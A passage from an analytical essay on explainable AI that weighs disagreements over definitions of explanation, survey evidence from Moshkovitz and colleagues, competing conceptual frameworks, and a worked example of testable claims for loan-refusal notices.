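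### How much researchers disagree

Evidence for the first step is easy to find but also easy to overstate. *Systematic Literature Review* (2025), a study of explainable AI (XAI) in education, counts 15 distinct definitions of XAI. Two are worded almost identically and describe techniques whose results human experts can understand. Others differ more. One defines XAI as a field of research, and another as the ability of machines to explain their own decisions.

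Zhang and colleagues found a wider gap between definitions of explainability. Some scholars define it by the features that influence an output, while others include everything that makes an AI system easier to understand. A list of SHAP scores that nobody can understand would satisfy only the first definition, while a training course for doctors might satisfy only the second.

Moshkovitz and colleagues looked at how often papers define their goals at all. They collected 617 papers on explainability from three leading machine-learning conferences, NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR. They describe the papers as dating from 2023–2024, although their results also include ICLR 2025. A language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, then answered 20 yes-or-no questions about what each paper claimed. These are some of the results, averaged over six conference meetings:

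| What the paper claims | Share of papers |
|---|---|
| Its main contribution is a new method | 77% |
| It tests the faithfulness of explanations | 56% |
| It mainly studies models that are readable by design | 50% |
| It mainly studies post-hoc explanations | 25% |
| It proposes a new evaluation metric | 17% |
| It gives a formal mathematical definition of explainability or interpretability | 11% |
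| It includes a user study | 11% |

The coding is rough. Moshkovitz and colleagues checked 25 of the language model's answers by hand, about one per question, and agreed with 22 (88%). High agreement also means little for rare features, because if 11% of papers contain a definition, a program that always answered "no" would be right about 89% of the time. But only a large error would remove the contrast with new methods. For the true share of papers with definitions to be 30%, the language model would have had to miss nearly two-thirds of them.

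The wording of the question about definitions is a bigger problem, because the question is whether a paper mathematically defines explainability or interpretability as a whole. A paper that precisely defined one kind of counterfactual explanation, such as "the smallest change that gets this loan approved", might well get a "no", even though Moshkovitz and colleagues give counterfactual explanations as an example of a clear objective. They also say that a problem statement doesn't have to be purely mathematical. The 11% may therefore understate how many papers meet the standard that Moshkovitz and colleagues set.

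The papers also only partly match the argument. Moshkovitz and colleagues criticise post-hoc methods, but twice as many of the papers claim to study models that are readable by design as claim to study post-hoc methods. The results do not show whether papers on post-hoc methods define their goals more or less often than the rest.

They repeated the analysis on smaller sets of papers from a computer vision conference and a language-processing conference in 2025. Formal definitions were even rarer in these papers (0% and 4%), but user studies were more common (19% and 20%).

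### Testing a claim without a general definition

The second step is too strong if it means every test needs a general definition of explanation. Adebayo and colleagues didn't need one to show that guided backpropagation gives nearly the same map for a trained network and a random one. They only needed a claim that an experiment could refute, in this case that the map depends on what the network has learned. Moshkovitz and colleagues themselves recommend these checks as an example of falsifiable research.

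Vague claims do make testing harder. Language models contain attention weights, which set how much the model draws on each word when it processes another, and some researchers treat these weights as explanations. In 2019, *Attention is not Explanation* prompted a reply, *Attention is not not Explanation*. Moshkovitz and colleagues blame such disputes on the many tests of faithfulness, which all measure different things. Both sides can run sound experiments and still disagree if they haven't agreed on what the weights should show.

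Longo and colleagues, whose manifesto lists 28 open problems for XAI, say the field lacks evaluation metrics that apply across studies and settings. Yet they describe Quantus, a software package with more than 30 metrics. Researchers seem to have little basis for choosing among the many metrics that already exist.

Longo and colleagues also point out that nobody has settled when an explanation counts as wrong, which matters for assigning blame. Suppose a hospital's model misses a heart attack, and the explanation attributes the output mostly to a blood pressure reading that a nurse typed in incorrectly. The hospital might blame the nurse, even if the model would have made the same mistake with the correct reading. Clearing the nurse requires showing that the explanation was wrong, which is possible only if it includes a claim that evidence could contradict. "Blood pressure was important"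 is too vague for that, but "with the correct reading, the model would have detected the heart attack" is easy to check.

### Many methods and few signs of progress

For the third step, Moshkovitz and colleagues surveyed people who work with explanations. The main results concern the 34 of 43 respondents who had used post-hoc methods. They named 40 different methods, and even among feature attributions, 24 mentions were spread over 16 techniques.

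Of the respondents, 52.9% had chosen a method because it was easy to use or well documented, and 47.1% because it was popular. Only 29.4% mentioned rigorous research. While 44.1% did not know how to check the quality of an explanation and 23.5% had not checked whether their explanations were correct, 76.5% said explanations had helped them moderately or significantly.

The last figure is hard to interpret. Of the 34 respondents, 26 gave the first answer and 15 gave the second, so at least seven found explanations helpful without knowing how to check their quality. Explanations can be useful as hints even when nobody can judge their overall quality. If a heatmap makes an engineer suspect that a model relies on a watermark, the engineer can test this by removing the watermark and running the model again. But people can also feel helped when they aren't, as the data scientists in Kaur and colleagues'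 study did. The survey can't distinguish these possibilities because it relied on people's own judgment of whether explanations helped them.

The survey was also small. Even if the 34 people had been a random sample, the true share who couldn't check an explanation's quality could be from about 29% to 61%. They were volunteers, and Moshkovitz and colleagues acknowledge that people who found explanations useful may have been more likely to respond. About 71% worked in academia, so the survey provides little evidence about companies.

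Moshkovitz and colleagues infer too much from one survey result. They conclude that practitioners ignore quantitative measures for checking explanations because nobody has shown that the measures matter in real work. Their evidence is that only 35.3% of respondents had used one. But the survey didn't ask the others why they hadn't, and some may not have known about the measures.

A large share of papers proposing new methods also does not prove a lack of progress. New methods may be just as common in other areas of machine learning, and Moshkovitz and colleagues give no figure for comparison. Researchers also know far more about the weaknesses of LIME and SHAP than they did in 2017. Much of that knowledge came from critical tests and from proofs that some requirements conflict, which were only possible once the requirements had been defined. This is some of the best evidence for conceptual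 work, but it also shows that the field has made progress without a general definition of an explanation.

### Whether the foundations have to come first

One objection to conceptual foundations is that it is too early for them. If many existing methods are broken, a theory built around them could make their mistakes look respectable, and it might be better to discard them and try something else. Moshkovitz and colleagues reply that foundations can also be goals and tests that future methods have to meet, not just theorems about existing methods.

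That reply works for the goals of a single paper, but a general theory looks less likely given the history of philosophy. Mattioli and colleagues' timeline of scientific explanation includes ten accounts proposed between 1948 and 2005. Philosophers still disagree, and scientists have carried on their work without a settled account.

Deep learning is another example of practice preceding theory. Engineers found network designs that worked long before anyone could explain why, and the theory is still incomplete. Moshkovitz and colleagues answer that deep learning had a clear signal of progress, since predictions became measurably more accurate, while XAI has no such signal. This is a good reply, but it shows only that XAI needs a way to measure progress, which is a narrower conclusion than theirs. Researchers who built image classifiers had no agreed theory of vision, but anyone could measure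 a new network on ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs. Moshkovitz and colleagues themselves ask what the ImageNet of XAI would be, and a shared benchmark may help the field more than a shared definition.

A benchmark for explanations would be harder to build than image benchmarks were. Most people agree on whether a photograph shows a dog, whatever they plan to do with it, but the right explanation of a refused loan depends on whether the reader is the applicant or an auditor. The benchmark would need a separate answer for each.

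Sarkar, a researcher at Microsoft, points out that models come before explanations, and that a model can be useful even when both it and its explanation are incorrect. Moshkovitz and colleagues also consider the argument that quick, informal methods bring benefits sooner, but reply that core principles could bring larger and more lasting ones. Both claims are forecasts, and the surveys can't show which is right.

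Doshi-Velez and Kim's scheme suggests a more direct approach, which is to choose a task and measure whether an explanation helps people do it. A trial of insulin doses doesn't require a theory of explanation. Moshkovitz and colleagues largely agree and advise against a single universal benchmark. They insist only that each study state its task, its users and what counts as success. However, the results of such studies are hard to combine. Researchers can learn little about loan applicants from a trial with doctors unless they describe both studies in comparable terms, such as how much the readers know and how often the model is wrong.

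### Doing without explanations

Some critics think the field can manage without the concept. Longo and colleagues describe a camp that considers definitions futile or unnecessary, and cite the philosopher Krishnan as an example. Krishnan argues that words like "interpretable" have no precise meaning when applied to algorithms, so they are of little help in solving the problems that led people to demand explanations.

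Many of those problems have more direct solutions. An auditor who wants to know whether a lender's model favours men can compare approval and repayment rates for men and women, without explaining individual decisions. This comparison helps show how the model treats a whole group, but it doesn't tell an applicant what to change. And a company that must give a customer an explanation under European law still has to give one, even if the concept is unclear.

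Longo and colleagues prefer to define the terms. At a minimum, they want authors to always say what they mean by them. More ambitiously, they propose comparing existing definitions and settling on one for each term. The minimum would already address much of Krishnan's complaint, since a term can be precise in one paper even if other papers use it differently.

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), Cynthia Rudin argues for using readable models instead of post-hoc explanations in serious cases, and rejects the idea that readable models are necessarily less accurate. With a readable model, nobody has to ask whether a separate explanation is faithful. Rudin also co-wrote the 2026 position paper, which recommends readable models where they are feasible but notes that many modern models, including language models, have no known readable version.

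The conceptual questions remain even when models are readable. Nine people in Moshkovitz and colleagues' survey used only such models, and all nine found them at least moderately helpful. But three did not know how to check the quality of an explanation, and three had trouble explaining the results to end users. Nine people are too few to compare with the other group, but in the much larger apartment experiments, people could see every weight of a linear model and still missed its errors.

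In *The Allure of Simplicity*, Grote compares XAI with two alternatives for medicine: interpretable models, and reliabilism, which bases trust on a model's record of being right. Grote argues that opacity is a problem insofar as it makes it harder to ensure that a model works in new settings or to help clinicians and machines make good decisions together. On this view, a hospital should prefer whichever approach best serves those goals, which it can determine by testing.

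Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) make the most sweeping proposal, arguing in *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* that attempts to reform XAI may only add to its confusion. They cite Hoffman's study of 34 XAI systems, most of which gave shallow explanations. Users benefited most from interacting with the system, but few systems allowed it.

Their argument depends heavily on their definition of XAI as explaining a black box with a second, approximate model or with importance scores. They reason that if the second model were completely faithful, the first would no longer be a black box. So the second must be unfaithful, or nobody can know whether it is faithful. Like Rudin's argument that explanations of complex models must be wrong, this reasoning applies to surrogates but not to counterfactuals.

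Afroogh and colleagues limit their criticism to post-hoc explanations meant to win users' trust, and they accept that the same tools can help with debugging. Their main replacement is verification, in which experts test a system's predictions against established knowledge and real outcomes. Verification would help a hospital decide whether to buy a system. It is harder in lending, because a bank never finds out whether the people it refused would have repaid, and an applicant can't learn from a certificate what to change. They also propose rigorous scientific foundations, which they call "AI Epistemology", so even their plan to replace XAI includes some of the work that Moshkovitz and colleagues want.

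### Competing foundations

Definitions of an explanation can multiply as easily as methods for producing one. *Defining Explainable AI for Requirements Analysis* (2026) sorts explanations by source, depth and scope, and proposes that these three cover every possible explanation. Rizzo, Veneri and colleagues, in *Machine Learning Models Explanations As Interpretations of Evidence*, treat an explanation as evidence from the model combined with the meaning a person gives it. Zhong (2026), in *GFGE*, uses five roles, including interpreting the data and interpreting the output, to describe how methods produce explanations.

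A useful foundation should rule out some methods. Zhong's framework can represent every method, including LIME, SHAP, counterfactuals and readable models, so researchers can't use it to decide which ones to abandon. That breadth makes it a good way to record how someone produced an explanation. But Zhong acknowledges that fitting a method into the framework does not show that the method's explanations are faithful or that anyone understands them.

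*In Terms of Explainability* (2026) defines an explanation as information that helps a particular kind of person understand something, in a given context and for a given goal. Under this definition, a chart that its readers can't understand is not an explanation. The false but convincing explanations in the ECG study would qualify only if a false explanation can give understanding, which philosophers dispute.

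Other proposals are stricter about what counts as a correct explanation. In *Explainable AI needs formalization*, Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024) object that popular methods assign importance to features unrelated to what a model predicts. They want researchers to define each problem formally before designing a method for it. They expect this to produce a different notion of correctness for each kind of use, so their foundation doesn't depend on a single definition of explanation.

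In *Position: Explainable AI is Causality in Disguise*, Karimi (2026) argues instead that XAI already has a ground truth, the causal model that governs the system in question, although this model is hard to find. On this view, questions about data, models and decisions are all causal.

The loan score shows a limit of this idea. We know exactly how the two ratings produce the score, yet integrated gradients and Shapley values divide the credit differently. We can use the rule to work out what would happen if the second rating rose by 0.01, but not how to share 0.50 points between two ratings when neither could earn any points alone. Karimi's view may still be a good reason to ask more often what would happen if a rating changed, because that question has a definite answer.

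### What a definition could fix

Some of the failures in earlier sections come from unclear concepts, while others would remain however carefully researchers chose their words:

| Failure | Would a definition fix it? |
|---|---|
| Papers use "stability" for two different properties | Yes |
| Tests of fidelity rank methods differently | Largely, because a stated use shows which test matters |
| Users don't know how wide to make LIME's neighbourhood | Partly |
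| SHAP changes the order of nearly equal features between runs | No, this takes more computation or an honest report of a tie |
| No attribution can both give useful advice and avoid sudden jumps for some models | No, but it can force a developer to say which one matters more |
| Clinicians follow a biased model although its explanation reveals the bias | No, researchers have to find out what helps by testing it on clinicians |
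| A company answers a more convenient question than the customer asked | Only if someone enforces it |

Clarifying the question solves only part of the problem with LIME's neighbourhood. Moshkovitz and colleagues complain that users have to choose the neighbourhood's width without knowing what aspect of the explanation it controls. Suppose an applicant asks what would happen if their income rose by up to £5,000. LIME should then compare incomes within that range and keep everything else the same, so the question determines the neighbourhood. But if the model approves everyone above a certain income and nobody below it, a straight line will still fit badly.

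The problem in the last row is more about power than concepts. Longo and colleagues note that a system can follow a logical path from inputs to output and still be illegal or unfair. They want people to be able to contest such decisions, and companies to justify them. A definition could help a court recognise that a company has evaded the question, but the customer still needs a way to bring the case.

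### A foundation for one explanation

A foundation can be as modest as four statements about one explanation: the question it answers, the person it is for, a claim that could turn out to be false, and a test of that claim. Moshkovitz and colleagues' checklist for papers asks for much the same. It also requires a test of faithfulness that suits the stated goal, and it doesn't accept vague benefits such as "helps trust". A lender could write the following for the notices it sends to refused applicants:

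| Part | For the loan notice |
|---|---|
| Question | Which single change to a rating would have led to approval, with everything else as it is? |
| User | A refused applicant with no technical training |
| Claim | Every change in a notice leads to approval, and people who read the notice choose a change that works more often than people who read a plain refusal |
| Test | Enter each change into the model, then show 200 people the notice and 200 others a plain refusal, and ask what they would change |

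Under the model that uses the lower of two ratings, an applicant with ratings of 0.40 and 0.30 can't reach the threshold of 0.51 by raising only one, so the question has no answer for them. The lender has to allow notices with two changes. It can discover this by working through such a case before it sends anyone useless advice. Definitions often improve when people try to use them, which is one reason not to insist on finishing the conceptual work first.

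The second half of the claim could also turn out to be false. With 200 people in each group, the test would measure the difference between the groups to within about 10 percentage points. If 60% of the people with the notice chose a change that works, compared with 40% of the others, the notice would clearly have helped. If the figures were 52% and 48%, the test would not show whether it had helped.

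An engineer who wants to know whether the model uses age needs a different set of statements. One might be that changing only the age in 1,000 applications never changes the score. A single exception would refute it. The notice to applicants would be useless to the engineer, even if it did well in its own test.

Trials with people are slow and expensive, so Moshkovitz and colleagues suggest replacing them with automatic measures once researchers have shown that these predict success at the task. The lender could write ten versions of its notice, score each one automatically, and test how many people each version helps to find a change that works. If the versions with higher scores help more people, the lender can use the score to screen later versions. If they don't, the lender should stop using the score for this purpose, even if it is mathematically sound.
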